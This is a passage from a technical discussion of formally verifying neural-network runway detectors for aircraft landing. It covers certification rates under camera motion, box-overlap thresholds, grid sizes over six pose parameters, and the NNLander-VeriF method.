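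They certified 16% of correctly classified pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds. The network had no robust training, though its training pictures included random rotations and changes of perspective.

A detector must return a box around the runway, and the correct box moves with the camera. The proof must therefore commonly show that the predicted and correct boxes overlap enough, rather than that one score stays the highest. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For a distant runway in a box of 5 by 5 pixels, a sideways error of one pixel gives 20/30 = 0.67, and an error of two pixels gives 15/35 = 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the proof must keep the sideways error below two pixels at every camera position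 in the range. Many detectors also propose several boxes and discard all but the best, so the proof must cover that choice.

A detector would need pictures larger than 32 by 32 to find a runway early in the approach. An aircraft's position and orientation also have six parameters that can all change at once, so with 100 cells per parameter, Super-DeepG's grid would have 10¹² cells for each piece of the range.

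A landing system also has to turn the box into a position relative to the runway, and that position into a control action. Estornell and colleagues cite NNLander-VeriF, which derives constraints on the picture directly from a range of camera positions, but only for a rotation combined with a shift.
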